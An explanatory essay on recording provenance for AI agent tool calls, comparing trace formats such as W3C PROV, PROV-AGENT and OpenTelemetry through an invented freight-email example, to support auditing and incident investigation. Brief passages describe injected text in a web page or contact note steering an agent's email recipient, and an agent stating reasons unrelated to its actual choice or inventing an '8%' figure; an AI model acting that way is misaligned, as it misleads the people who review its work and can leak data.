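# Recording why an AI agent called a tool and how it used the result

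## What does the record of a tool call contain, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a language model that software, called the harness, runs in a loop. On its own, a language model only turns text into more text, so the harness gives it tools, which are functions that do things like search files, query a database, add up a column or send an email. When an agent does something surprising, the people responsible for it usually check its trace, the stored record of the run in order of time. The trace normally shows which tools ran and what they returned, but it seldom shows why the agent made a call, where the values it passed came from, or which of its later statements and actions relied on the result.

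### The agent loop

Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, describes tool use as a contract in which the model only emits a structured request and other code carries it out. The harness, the code that runs the tools, first sends the model the user's message and a description of each available tool. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which names a function and gives the values to pass to it (its arguments). The harness runs the function, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which replies again. The loop normally ends when a reply contains no tool call.

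Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it answers one message. Codex builds each new prompt by adding the latest output to the end of an exact copy of the previous prompt. The model's input therefore grows until it passes a size limit, and the harness then replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents the conversation so far. At each step, the model can use only this input and what it learned in training.

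### What the harness stores

Every pass through the loop leaves a request and a result. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request contains an identifier, the tool's name and an object holding the arguments. The result contains the same identifier, so that the harness can match it to the request, along with the output and an optional error flag. Codex stores nearly the same fields under slightly different names. Logging software adds the time, so the generic record of a tool call contains an identifier, the tool name, the arguments, the result and the time. Some logs hold less, because OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open standard for monitoring software, leaves out arguments and results unless someone opts in.

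None of these fields records why the model called the tool or where the arguments came from. Nearby text sometimes looks like a reason. In Anthropic's sample response, the model writes "I'll check the current weather in San Francisco for you" just before it calls a weather tool, but that sentence only restates the call. Codex also keeps a reasoning item beside the call. Bolin's example contains a short readable summary and a block of encrypted text that OpenAI's servers can decrypt but the person running the agent cannot.

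*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies of agent logs and scores logging systems separately on whether they record inputs and results, run-time figures such as timings and cost, and reasoning. A system counts as recording reasoning only if it explicitly records a plan or rationale, so prompts, responses and visible actions are not enough. A long log can therefore contain complete inputs, results and run-time figures but no reasoning. The survey concludes that detailed logs do not necessarily supply sufficient evidence.

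### Four calls and an email

In an invented example, someone at a company asks an AI office assistant, "What did we spend on freight in the third quarter? Send the figure to Dana." The assistant makes four tool calls and stops.

| Call | Time | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | search_files | query: "freight" | F-118 |
| 2 | 10:02:14 | sum_column | file: F-118; from: 1 July; to: 30 September | 412,300 euros |
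| 3 | 10:02:17 | find_contact | name: "Dana" | Dana Ruiz; Dana Okoye |
| 4 | 10:02:21 | send_email | to: Dana Ruiz; text: "Freight cost 412,300 euros in the third quarter, up 8% on the previous quarter." | sent |

This is a good record by the usual standards of logging. It includes the arguments and result of every call, and anyone with access to the same files could repeat the sum. But it lacks three kinds of link between the rows.

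One thing the record leaves out is the reason for a call. The search returned F-118 and the agent added up a column in it, but the table doesn't show why F-118 was the right file. It might hold paid invoices, a budget or an abandoned draft. F-118 was the only file the search returned, but the right file might not contain the word "freight".

The record also leaves out the argument source, meaning where a value came from. The user wrote "third quarter", and the agent passed the dates for the calendar quarter, July to September. For a company whose financial year begins in April, the third quarter runs from October to December, so the email would report the wrong months. The row for call 2 doesn't show whether the agent was following a standing instruction to use calendar quarters or the model assumed them.

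The choice of Ruiz is a slightly different problem. The output of call 3 names both Ruiz and Okoye, but the table doesn't record how the agent chose between them. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of provenance in agents, describes a more worrying version. A flat log may show that an agent retrieved a web page and later called an email tool, but not whether the recipient came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning. If an attacker wrote the page and the recipient came from it, the email could be data theft.

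Finally, the record leaves out downstream use, meaning any later claim, call, stored memory or action that relies on a tool's output. The figure of 412,300 euros in the email exactly matches the output of call 2, so a reader can make a fair guess at where it came from. The email also says "up 8%", which implies a second-quarter total of about 382,000 euros, but no tool in this run returned either number. The agent may have seen the 8% figure in an earlier conversation, or the model may have made it up, and call 4 went through without an error either way.

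### Provenance, and how far it gets

People who manage data have long dealt with questions of this kind under the name of provenance. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published a general model for it, and most later work on agents borrows from that model. W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines provenance as a record of who and what had a part in making a piece of data or some other thing, in shaping it or in passing it on. It has three basic kinds of thing:

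- An **entity** is a thing with some fixed aspects, whether physical, digital or conceptual. A file, a number and an email are all entities.
- An **activity** is something that takes time to happen and that uses, changes or produces entities. A tool call is an activity.
- An **agent** is something that bears some form of responsibility for an activity, for an entity or for another agent's activity. This is wider than "AI agent". The office assistant qualifies as running software, and so do the user and the company.

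Relations join these things together. An activity *used* an entity if it began to make use of it. An entity *was generated by* an activity if the activity finished producing it, and the entity must not have existed before. In W3C's own notation, calls 1 and 2 come out roughly like this:

```
activity(call_1, [ prov:type="search_files" ])
used(call_1, query_1)
wasGeneratedBy(hits_1, call_1)

activity(call_2, [ prov:type="sum_column" ])
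used(call_2, file_F118)
used(call_2, dates_2)
wasGeneratedBy(total_2, call_2)

wasAssociatedWith(call_1, assistant)
wasAssociatedWith(call_2, assistant)
```

Call 1 generated a list of search hits, `hits_1`, and not the file itself, which was already on the company's drive. The notation also separates each call from its output, whereas the table put both in one row. Wang and colleagues make the same split in their survey, reasoning that a call is an event, while an output has content that can be compared with other content. The total of 412,300 is now a separate object that a later claim can refer to.

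But no line in the drawing connects call 1, which ends in `hits_1`, to call 2, which begins from `file_F118` and `dates_2`. In reality, the model connected them when it read the search result and wrote the arguments of the next call. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends the W3C model to cover this step. It treats each run of the model as a separate activity that uses a prompt and generates a response, and it links a tool's execution to the model runs that informed it. In the freight example, this adds an activity between the two calls for the model run that used the user's request and `hits_1` and generated `dates_2`.

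The graph is now connected, but the new connection adds less information than it seems to, because the harness gives the model the whole conversation at every step. Each run of the model therefore "used" everything in the conversation so far. When the agent writes the email, its input contains the request, the search hits, the total and both contacts, and a `used` line to each of them is correct. But those lines don't show which item led the agent to choose Ruiz and which were only present.

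W3C anticipated the difficulty. Its standard has a stronger relation, derivation, for cases where one entity affected the making of another. The standard warns that an activity can use one entity and generate another without the second being derived from the first, as when a painter mixes a paint while making a painting but never puts it on the canvas. It deliberately leaves open how to establish a derivation. A record can also attach a plan to an activity, listing the steps an agent intended, which is the closest the standard comes to a place for recording a reason. A plan for the freight request might read "find the file, add up the column, look up Dana, send the email", but it would not explain the choice of F-118.

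Wang and colleagues argue in the provenance survey that logging more would be a mistake, at least for recording what each call used and generated. An ordinary call log already contains enough to work out these relations, and recording the same events in finer detail adds no new kind of link. They also list the rationale for a tool call among the things that older provenance and monitoring standards do not fully capture. This seems right for the freight example. If we logged every token the model emitted, we would have the letters of "Ruiz" one piece at a time, but we still wouldn't know why it was Ruiz.

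### Who asks for the missing links

A developer usually starts from a wrong answer and works backwards. Souza and colleagues want a provenance graph to show, among other things, which input led an agent to a particular decision and which outputs a given interaction affected. Their test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer feeds into its decision about the next, so one error can spread through the whole part. For the freight request, the developer would ask which piece of the input produced "1 July". If F-118 turns out to be a budget, the developer would also want to find every other email and report that took a number from it.

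An auditor cares more about who is responsible for a bug than about the bug itself. *Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that no agent system can be accountable unless someone can reconstruct its behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Two of the properties it asks for are that an auditor can recover the actions and can attribute responsibility for them. The four rows do well on the first property but fail on the second. Responsibility for choosing Ruiz depends on whether the user had once told the assistant "Dana always means Dana Ruiz" or the model picked the first name on a list, and the rows don't record which happened.

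*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log tool calls, parameters and outputs, as well as rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information on decisions. A harness can record the calls, parameters and outputs by itself. It can't directly observe how retrieved information influenced a decision, so that part of the advice is harder to follow.

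*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a product manager who reads in a chatbot's answer that 31.30% of users abandon their sessions between cart and checkout, and who reasonably wonders which users the percentage is based on. The generated code shows that it is based on all South African mobile users, but the manager does not read code. The chatbot subtracted the 36% of those users who reached checkout from the 67.3% who put something in a cart.

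Law and colleagues built a chatbot that links each such claim to the steps behind it. They ran two experiments, each with 90 participants, who saw claims with these citations, with code, or with no explanation. When every claim was correct, participants tended to rate claims with citations as more accurate than claims with no explanation. When some claims contained deliberate errors, participants rated the wrong ones as less accurate with citations than with code or no explanation. The experiments measured the perceived accuracy of claims about website visits, so they don't show how a busy colleague would treat an email. Still, they suggest that a readable link from a number to its origin helps people doubt the numbers that are wrong. Dana would want to know which months the 412,300 covers and what baseline the 8% increase is measured from.

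Suppose Dana Ruiz works for an outside supplier, so the email to her disclosed what the company spends on freight. An incident investigator would then look for the cause. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort possible causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, tools and information it had) and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. The email to Ruiz could fall under any of these. The cause may have been contextual, because the user's "Dana" was ambiguous and the contact tool gave no job titles, or it may have been a cognitive error, if the model received both names but overlooked Okoye.

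The harness could also have been at fault. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. A harness that passed on only the first match from `find_contact` would have caused a similar problem here. For such cases, Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools. They point out that existing incident databases, which rely on voluntary reports, usually lack sensitive material such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting). Even a full chain of thought would not expose the harness fault directly. The investigator would need to compare the text that reached the model after call 3 with the two names that the tool returned.

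## What would it mean to know why a call was made?

Someone who asks why the agent emailed Dana Ruiz may want to know what reason the agent gave, what caused it to pick her, what evidence justifies the choice, or who authorised the email. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

### Four answers about one email

Suppose that just before call 4 of the freight request, the model wrote, "Dana Ruiz is the usual contact for freight, so I'll send it to her," but the log didn't record it. That sentence is the model's stated reason, though no message or tool output in the run had mentioned a usual contact. A developer then reruns the step several times with the two contacts in the opposite order, and each time the email goes to Okoye, so the order of the list caused the choice.

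The company directory, which the agent never opened, lists Ruiz as an account manager at a supplier and Okoye as the company's own freight controller. On this evidence, the user almost certainly meant Okoye. The user had authorised an email to somebody called Dana, but a company rule bars staff from sending spending figures to suppliers, and nobody had waived it.

The answers can also differ when the agent gets it right. If the directory had described Ruiz as the freight controller, the evidence would have justified the email and the rule would have permitted it, but the order of the list would still have caused it. The developer would still have reason to complain, because the agent may respond to the next request to "send it to Sam" by emailing whichever Sam is listed first.

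An instruction can have authority without affecting the agent's choice. The user may have said weeks ago that "Dana" always means Dana Ruiz, and the harness may have dropped that message when it shortened the conversation. It is more dangerous when text without authority does affect the choice. If `find_contact` also returned a notes field, someone at the supplier could have written "use for all freight reports" beside Ruiz's name. The note might then lead the agent to choose Ruiz and also look like evidence for that choice, although its writer had no authority over the company's email.

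### Why and where in databases

Database researchers worked on a simpler form of this problem 25 years ago. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) distinguishes two ways to trace the result of a database query back to its source. The why-provenance of a result is the source data that influenced its presence in the output, and its where-provenance is the place in the source from which the query took the value.

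Buneman, Khanna and Tan's slides *Data Provenance* (2001) give an example with three composers: Bach and Handel, both born in 1685, and Mozart, born in 1756. The query asks for everyone born before the average year. In standard notation it looks like this:

```
SELECT name, born
FROM composer
WHERE born < (SELECT AVG(born) FROM composer)
```

The average is about 1709, so the result has two rows, Bach and Handel. The 1685 beside Bach's name came from a single cell, the birth year in his row. Handel's row has the same birth year, so we couldn't have identified the source just by searching for 1685. Bach's row is in the result partly because Mozart is in the table. Without Mozart, the average would be exactly 1685, nobody in the table would have been born before it, and the result would be empty.

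Handel's row also went into the average, so it had some influence on the result. But if we delete it, the average rises to 1720.5 and Bach stays. Influence in this sense is broader than cause as we used it for Ruiz, where changing the input had to change the outcome. The slides list aggregation, which includes averaging, among the issues that still needed work.

For many queries, a program can compute both kinds of provenance by analysing the text of the query, which specifies the values to copy and the conditions a row must meet. The `sum_column` tool is close enough to a query for a similar method to work on the total of 412,300. The choice of recipient is harder to trace. The name "Dana Ruiz" probably came from the output of call 3, so we can guess its where-provenance. But the choice of Ruiz over Okoye came from the model's internal computation, which we can't simply read as we would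 a `WHERE` clause.

### The reason as a kind of provenance

Why-provenance also leaves out purpose. The table and the query explain why Bach is in the result, but not why anyone wanted a list of composers born before the average year. *A Semantic Foundation for Provenance Management* (Ram and Liu, 2012) includes purpose in a model called W7, which treats provenance as the history of events in an object's life, from creation to deletion. Seven questions describe each event: what happened, when, where, how, who did it, which instruments or software they used, and why. For a photograph, the answer to "why" might be that the photographer needed it for a magazine article.

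The row for call 4 answers several of these, but not "why". Ram and Liu based their model on the philosopher Mario Bunge's account of things and events, and found a counterpart there for each of the seven except "why". They also expected "why" to be the only one likely to need human input. An AI agent's model can write a reason for every call without that input. But it could fill the field with the sentence about a "usual contact" whether or not that was the true reason.

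Zednik, Fox and colleagues (2009), in *Semantic Provenance for Science Data Products*, tried to store justifications for images from a solar observatory in Hawaii. They wanted to answer questions such as "Why does this data look bad?" The observer's notes on the weather could help explain a poor image, but they were not distributed with it. The format they chose, Proof Markup Language, stores each conclusion with its justification and records the process that ran separately from the rule it followed. This suits a calibration procedure written beforehand. For call 4, the process would be a run of the model, and the rule would be blank unless the company had one about ambiguous names.

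Much the same difficulty arises with human analysts. In *Characterizing Provenance in Visualization and Data Analysis*, Ragan, Endert and colleagues (2015) reviewed 50 papers and distinguished the provenance of data, visualisations, interactions, insights and rationale. By rationale they mean the intentions and reasoning behind an analyst's decisions. Software can log every click, but intentions are internal, so they think a complete record of rationale is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to obtain. Constantly asking analysts to explain themselves also disrupts the analysis.

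However, Ragan and colleagues cite a study that found that people could infer a significant amount of an analyst's reasoning from system logs. In their experience, this is easiest when events follow a normal sequence, and notes matter most where the analyst departs from it. The same seems true of the freight request, where a search followed by a sum hardly needs explaining but a choice between two people called Dana does. They advise anyone who describes a provenance system to make clear what it records explicitly, what a reader can infer and what it may not capture at all.

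### Nine relations and how to test for them

In their survey of provenance in agents, Wang and colleagues propose a scheme that separates most of these senses of "why". It represents a run as a graph with nine types of relation, grouped into four families, and each family has its own kind of test.

| Family and test | Relation | Meaning | Freight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic support: compare the two contents | Support | One item gives good grounds for a claim or step | The total from call 2 supports the cost in the email |
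| | Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | Another file gives 398,000 euros for the same costs and months |
| | Invalidate | A later item makes an earlier one unusable | The finance team withdraws the figures in F-118, so the claim no longer stands |
| Content derivation: check whether one content is a transformation of the other | Derive | One item's content came from another's | The cost in the email is a copy of the total from call 2 |
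| Causal dependence: change or remove an item and run again | Trigger | Something made a step happen at all | "Send the figure to Dana" led to an email |
| | Depend-on | Something shaped how a step ran | The order of the contacts decided the recipient |
| Procedural dependence: read the harness's records | Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | The model run before call 4 received both contacts |
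| | Generate | A step produced an item | Call 3 produced the list of contacts |
| | Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | The assistant overwrites a stored note about who "Dana" is |

Evidence supports a claim if a reader who takes the evidence as given judges that it strengthens the grounds for the claim beyond a threshold that the annotators fixed in advance. This judgment does not depend on what the agent did, including whether it read or cited the evidence. To judge support for a step, the annotators must first write out the proposition that would justify the step, such as "Dana Ruiz is the person the user meant". A list with two Danas on it does not support that proposition, but a stored note that "Dana means Dana Ruiz" would, even if the note was wrong, because the reader takes its content as given.

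A claim can derive from an earlier statement that doesn't support it. For example, a model might take a statement from an earlier conversation that freight costs had risen 8% on the previous year and turn it into "up 8% on the previous quarter".

The word "cause" can refer to what triggered a call or to what influenced its arguments. The user's request triggered the email, which the agent would have sent whatever order the contacts came back in. The order only affected who received it. Wang and colleagues distinguish these two relations partly because safeguards do. One safeguard may block a call altogether, while another checks whether untrusted data has reached its arguments.

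The contact list influenced the choice of Ruiz but didn't justify it. The model run used the list, the recipient's name derives from it, and call 4 depended on it. However, the list doesn't support choosing Ruiz over Okoye.

None of the nine relations covers authority directly. Wang and colleagues considered a link from an action to the policy that permitted it, but left it out because the work they reviewed expresses policy only indirectly. They leave open whether to add it. A tenth relation would have to answer a question that the other nine can't and have its own test.

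The email to Ruiz suggests that authority would qualify. If we treat the company rule as evidence, we can check whether its text supports the claim that the assistant may write to a supplier, but that comparison doesn't show whether the rule was in force that day or whether its author had the power to make it. The scheme already relies on such judgements, because one item can invalidate another only if it is at least as authoritative as the other's basis.

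### Order in time and the evidence view

A log lists calls in order of time, but a call doesn't necessarily depend on the one before it. Wang and colleagues deliberately leave "follows" out of their relations and store the order as timestamps. Call 3 came three seconds after call 2, but looking up Dana required nothing from the freight total, so the agent could have made the two calls in either order. A missing link means only that nobody has established a dependence, and there may still be one.

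Timestamps can rule out some causal links. If the agent had opened the company directory after it sent the email, the directory could not have caused the choice of Ruiz. It could still support or undermine the choice, because evidence doesn't have to come before the claim it supports.

Some tools keep only the links that matter for checking claims. Wang and colleagues call this evidence tracing and define it as a partial view of the graph. The view keeps the support and derivation families of links and discards the causal and procedural ones. It also adds a "candidate" link between an item and a claim if the item's content could have reached the claim during the run, but nobody has yet judged whether the item supports or invalidates the claim. In their worked example with 20 links, the view keeps seven, drops 13 and adds four candidates.

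Two different runs can therefore produce the same evidence view. For the freight request, the view would show that the amount in the email came from the total, but not that the order of the contacts decided who received it, which an investigator who suspects data theft needs to know.

The candidate links also have a weakness. Each model run receives the whole conversation, so by the survey's definition a candidate link joins the contact list to the sentence about freight costs, even though the names had nothing to do with the figure.

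### How a link came to exist

Two links of the same type can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Wang and colleagues label each link with its origin. The harness records instrumented links as it runs, and the agent asserts declared links. A person, a model or a test derives inferred links afterwards, and a program computes candidate links from the rest of the graph. Use and Generate links are always instrumented, but Support links never are, because no harness can detect whether one text gives good grounds for another.

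Labeling links as declared or inferred lets the graph record disagreements between the two. If the email had cited F-118 as the source of its figure, the graph would contain a declared Support link. But if F-118 were a budget, an annotator would find that it doesn't support a claim about actual spending, and the missing inferred link would reveal a citation error. A source can also support a claim without the agent citing it. Neither problem would show up if the graph didn't distinguish declared links from inferred ones.

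A link taken from a stated reason counts only as declared. If the harness stores the sentence about the "usual contact" accurately, the log proves that the model wrote it. But the sentence is another output of the model, not a measurement of the computation that chose Ruiz. Wang and colleagues point out that a model may cite a passage it did not use, or act on a stored memory that it never mentions. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments.

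The survey's scheme is not quite consistent, because it treats links from a stated reason as declared, while its table of possible origins allows Depend-on links only to be inferred. Read strictly, the table leaves out an agent's own account of what shaped a call. It would be more useful to keep that account as a declared link and record the result of any test beside it. In the freight example, the graph would then contain a declared link to a "usual contact" and an inferred link to the order of the list, and an investigator could see that they disagree.

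A log can show that one agent sent another a message, but not that the outcome would have been different without that message. Wang and colleagues therefore treat a finding that a particular agent or step was responsible as an inference.

### What finer logging can add

Wang and colleagues also argue that finer logging can't produce the missing causal and support links, because the level of detail is independent of where a link comes from. Establishing that call 4 depended on the contact list requires changing the list and rerunning the step, or tracing the data through the system. Establishing support requires judging the contents under a fixed protocol and reporting how far the judges agreed. They would therefore log each step and spend the rest of the budget on making steps replayable and on annotation. Without replay, they say, an audit can reconstruct what happened but can't show what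 would have happened otherwise.

The argument is convincing wherever the model makes the choice. But ordinary code in the harness can also make some choices, and the survey allows for one such exception. Suppose `sum_column` fails because someone has locked the file, and the harness automatically repeats every failed call. The error triggered the second call, and the harness can record that link as it happens. If the model had read the error message and decided to try again, the log might show the same two calls, but a reader would have to infer the link. Even in the automatic case, the record explains only why the second call happened, not where the dates in it first came from.

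Exact tracking of data is a less clear exception. Wang and colleagues count it among the ways of inferring dependence and describe it as a capability of the running system rather than a logging setting, so their argument is partly a matter of definition. If the model writes a line of code that means "send to the first contact" instead of typing a recipient, the harness that runs the code can record exactly which entry supplied the name, much as a database can. CaMeL, one of the defences in the survey, works along these lines by separating the flow of data from the decisions about what to do. Such a record would show where the name came from, but not why the model wrote "first".

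Even exact tracking requires deciding what to follow. Buneman and colleagues compare two queries that both find employees aged 30 and return their age. One copies the age from the table, while the other returns the number 30 written in the query. The results are always identical, but the first query suggests that the number came from the table, and the second suggests that it came from the query itself.

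An agent's code could raise the same problem. The instruction "if the list contains Dana Ruiz, send to Dana Ruiz" copies nothing from the list, yet whether Ruiz gets the email depends on the list. A tracker that followed only copied values would miss that dependence. One that also followed conditions would flag items that made no difference, just as Handel's row made no difference to whether Bach's was present.

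Replay also requires a log of the model's full input. The four rows of the freight table don't include it, so with those rows alone the developer could not have reversed the contacts and run the step again. A harness therefore needs to record more than an ordinary call log contains if someone is going to test causes later.

Ram and Liu recommend tracking provenance for small objects, such as one cell of a table instead of the whole table, because nobody can foresee how people will use provenance and they found it almost impossible to reconstruct later. This only appears to conflict with the advice of Wang and colleagues, who also want links to individual arguments in agents that use tools. For the freight email, this means treating the recipient, the amount and the percentage as separate items. If the email were a single item, a Support link from the total in call 2 would seem to cover the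 8% as well.

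## What can current trace formats record about a tool call?

A developer who wants to record the missing links in the freight request will usually start from an existing format, so that other people's software can read the log. PROV-AGENT comes from research on scientific workflows, OpenTelemetry's conventions come from monitoring ordinary software, and the Model Context Protocol is a common way to connect agents to tools. Each can record a lot about call 4, the email to Dana Ruiz, but none has a dedicated field for where an argument came from. The closest thing to a field for the reason for a call is a block of reasoning text, which OpenTelemetry's software leaves out by default.

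### Call 4 in PROV-AGENT

Souza and colleagues built PROV-AGENT by adding classes to W3C's entities, activities and agents. These are the ones that matter most for a tool call:

| Class | W3C type | Freight example |
|---|---|---|
| `AIAgent` | Agent | The office assistant |
| `AIModelInvocation` | Activity | The model run that wrote call 4 |
| `Prompt` | Entity | The text that the harness sent to the model for that run |
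| `ResponseData` | Entity | The model's reply, including the request to send an email |
| `AgentTool` | Activity | One execution of `send_email` |
| `DomainData` | Entity | The arguments of the call, and its result |

Each model run also uses an `AIModel`, which holds details such as the model's name, its provider and the settings for the run. In W3C's notation, call 4 would look roughly like this:

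```
used(model_run_4, prompt_4)
wasGeneratedBy(response_4, model_run_4)
wasAttributedTo(response_4, assistant)

wasInformedBy(call_4, model_run_4)
used(call_4, arguments_4)
wasGeneratedBy(result_4, call_4)
wasAssociatedWith(call_4, assistant)
```

The `wasInformedBy` line links the email call to the model run. In W3C's standard, one activity is informed by another if it used something the other generated, which the record doesn't have to name. So the line shows that the email call used something from the model run. It doesn't identify which part of the prompt led to Ruiz or show that a different prompt would have led to someone else.

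PROV-AGENT has no class for recording an agent's reason for calling a tool. If the model wrote the sentence about the "usual contact" before it called the tool, that sentence would be somewhere in `response_4`, and a reader would have to search for it.

`arguments_4` records the arguments' values but not where they came from. Because PROV-AGENT extends the W3C model, a developer could use W3C's derivation relation to link the recipient to the output of call 3. However, Flowcept's *Data Schemas* doesn't list derivation among PROV-AGENT's relations, and Souza and colleagues don't describe any code that would produce it. The developer would have to work out the source of each argument before writing the link.

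PROV-AGENT is better at recording how later steps use an output, provided that outputs pass from step to step as separate objects. But the total from call 2 reached the model inside `prompt_4`, along with the rest of the conversation, so a search that starts from the total will find the email only if the harness recorded that the total went into the prompt.

### How Flowcept captures the record

Souza and colleagues extended Flowcept, an open-source system, to collect these records. A developer marks each tool with a decorator, a line above a Python function that makes extra code run whenever the function does. The decorator records the function's inputs and outputs and links the call to the agent. Marking the tools takes little work because they already have well-defined arguments and return values. A wrapper around the model separately records each prompt and response.

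According to its documentation, Flowcept uses only two types of record, one for a workflow and one for a task. The task record for call 4 would contain the arguments in a field called `used`, the result in `generated`, and identifiers for the agent and related tasks.

In the paper's example code, unlike in the freight request, the tool calls the model. The tool, `evaluate_scores`, builds a prompt, sends it to OpenAI's GPT-4o model and returns an answer. The `wasInformedBy` link records that the tool consulted the model, but not why the tool was called.

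In the freight request, the model runs first and chooses the tool. `send_email` doesn't call a model, so the wrapper would record the model run and the decorator would record the email, but the published example doesn't show how Flowcept would link the two records. PROV-AGENT can represent that link, and the harness has the information to write it because it received the model's reply and then executed the call. For an agent that chooses its own tools, someone still has to add the step that records the link.

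### The metal printer

Souza and colleagues tried PROV-AGENT on a workflow for the metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. The printer builds a part in layers, sometimes thousands of them, and sensors collect data on each one. A physics model uses the data to explore how different decisions would affect the coming layers, and another program scores the options. The agent's tool then sends the scores, along with earlier decisions and guidance from users, to GPT-4o, which picks an option.

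The paper opens with four questions that a provenance graph should answer, and its evaluation turns these into five example queries:

- What is the full history of a decision, back to the first input?
- When the printer reached layer 2, what did the agent decide, what options did it have and what was its reasoning?
- What were the prompt and response behind a surprising decision?
- How did a decision influence later steps?
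- Where did erroneous data originate, and how did it spread?

The graph works well for the history query. Its links lead from the decision to the tool execution, then to the scores, the simulation result and the previous layer's decision, and eventually to the sensor data and the experiment's settings. Software can record all of these links as it runs.

The "reasoning" that the layer 2 query retrieves is only the scores, the simulation result and the model's response. Any explanation in the response is a stated reason, and nothing in the graph tests whether it is true.

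The influence query has a similar limit. It follows the `used` and `wasGeneratedBy` links from one decision to the last layer. Each decision is an input to the next, so the query returns every later decision, including any that would have been the same without the first. This is a sensible starting point for someone who has found a bad decision and wants to know which layers to inspect, but it only shows which layers the decision could have affected.

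A person or some other check also has to identify the faulty decision before the error query can run. The graph then narrows down where the fault could have entered. If the sensor data were wrong, they would be on the path, but so would the correct scores and settings, and an engineer would have to examine each of them.

Souza and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary. The live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so they ran the queries on a workflow that mimics the real one. They demonstrate that one graph can hold the agent's steps alongside ordinary workflow steps and that a user can search it, including through a chat window. They don't measure how often the graph helps someone find the true cause of an error or compare it with a plain log.

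### Call 4 in OpenTelemetry

PROV-AGENT is mainly a research format. Companies that already monitor their software are more likely to encounter OpenTelemetry, whose basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation with a name and a list of attributes. An agent run can produce an `invoke_agent` span for the whole run, a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines attributes on the `invoke_agent` span for the agent's name, identifier and version, and for the conversation.

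OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* works through a request about the weather in Paris. If we follow the same pattern and turn on every relevant option, a shortened record of call 4 looks like this:

In OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai` conventions, the span for a model call can record both a tool call and the reasoning the model output before it. The span includes the operation name (`chat`) and the finish reason (`tool_calls`). Two opt-in fields hold the conversation so far (`gen_ai.input.messages`) and the model's output (`gen_ai.output.messages`). For example, the output might contain a reasoning part that reads "Dana Ruiz is the usual contact for freight, so I'll send it to her," followed by a tool call part with an ID (`call_4`), the tool's name (`send_email`) and its arguments (to "Dana Ruiz", text "Freight cost ...").

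SPAN  execute_tool send_email
  gen_ai.operation.name            execute_tool
  gen_ai.tool.name                 send_email
  gen_ai.tool.call.id              call_4
  gen_ai.tool.call.arguments       to "Dana Ruiz", text "..."      opt-in
  gen_ai.tool.call.result          "sent"                          opt-in
```

This record does have a place for a stated reason. OpenTelemetry divides each message into parts, and one type of part is `reasoning`. In its example, a reasoning part just before the joke contains the model's text about how to build a joke around the word "trace". The sentence about the "usual contact" would also fit in a reasoning part.

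The reasoning part has only a type and some text, with no identifier linking it to a particular call. If the model writes one paragraph and then requests three tool calls in the same reply, a reader has to work out which sentences go with which call. The reasoning part can also hold only what the model's provider releases. Wang (2026) points out in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the spans for an agent's steps don't expose the model's private reasoning.

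`gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` records why the model stopped generating text, not why it called a tool. For call 4, the value `tool_calls` means that the model stopped to request a tool.

No attribute records where a tool call's argument came from. If the trace includes the input messages, a reader can search them for "Dana Ruiz" and find the name in the output of call 3. This works for text that the model copied, but a search for "1 July" in the messages before call 2 would find nothing, because the user wrote "third quarter" and the model supplied the date.

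OpenTelemetry also has a retrieval span, which can list the identifier and relevance score of each document a search returned. This list is also optional. For call 1, the list could show how highly the search tool ranked F-118. That might explain why the file came up, but it wouldn't show whether the agent checked that it was the right one.

Traces partly record how a tool's result was used later. When the harness passes a tool's output to the model, the output appears in the input messages as a `tool_call_response` with the identifier of the original call, so a reader can see which later model runs received the total of 412,300. As with PROV-AGENT, this shows that the total was available, but not whether a given sentence relied on it.

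The conventions also include an event for evaluation results, which can hold a score and an explanation. Someone who checked the email could use it to record that nothing in the run supports "up 8%". OpenTelemetry defines where to record that judgement, but a person or another program has to make it.

### What remains with the default settings

Most of the useful material in the record of call 4 is optional. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) describes the setting that controls whether message content and tool arguments are recorded, which defaults to `NO_CONTENT`. Under that default, the trace of the freight request would contain only the names and times of four tools and some figures about the model runs. It would not even include the email's recipient.

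The default also breaks the link between the spans. The `execute_tool` span keeps the identifier `call_4`, but the software didn't record the `chat` span's output message, which contains the matching identifier. The trace's parent-child structure may not supply the link either, because OpenTelemetry's examples describe the model and tool spans as likely to be siblings under a larger span. A reader would then have to match them by time, which is easy when one call follows each model run and harder when several run at once.

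The `chat` spans include the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the model's input, which could still help an investigator. This number normally grows as the conversation does, so a sudden fall may mean that the harness shortened the conversation and perhaps dropped an instruction.

Holloran warns that providers count input tokens differently. OpenAI's figure includes tokens cached from an earlier request, while Anthropic's main figure leaves them out. Under the convention, the count should include cached tokens, so software that copies Anthropic's figure directly can show a drop in input when the provider has only cached more of it.

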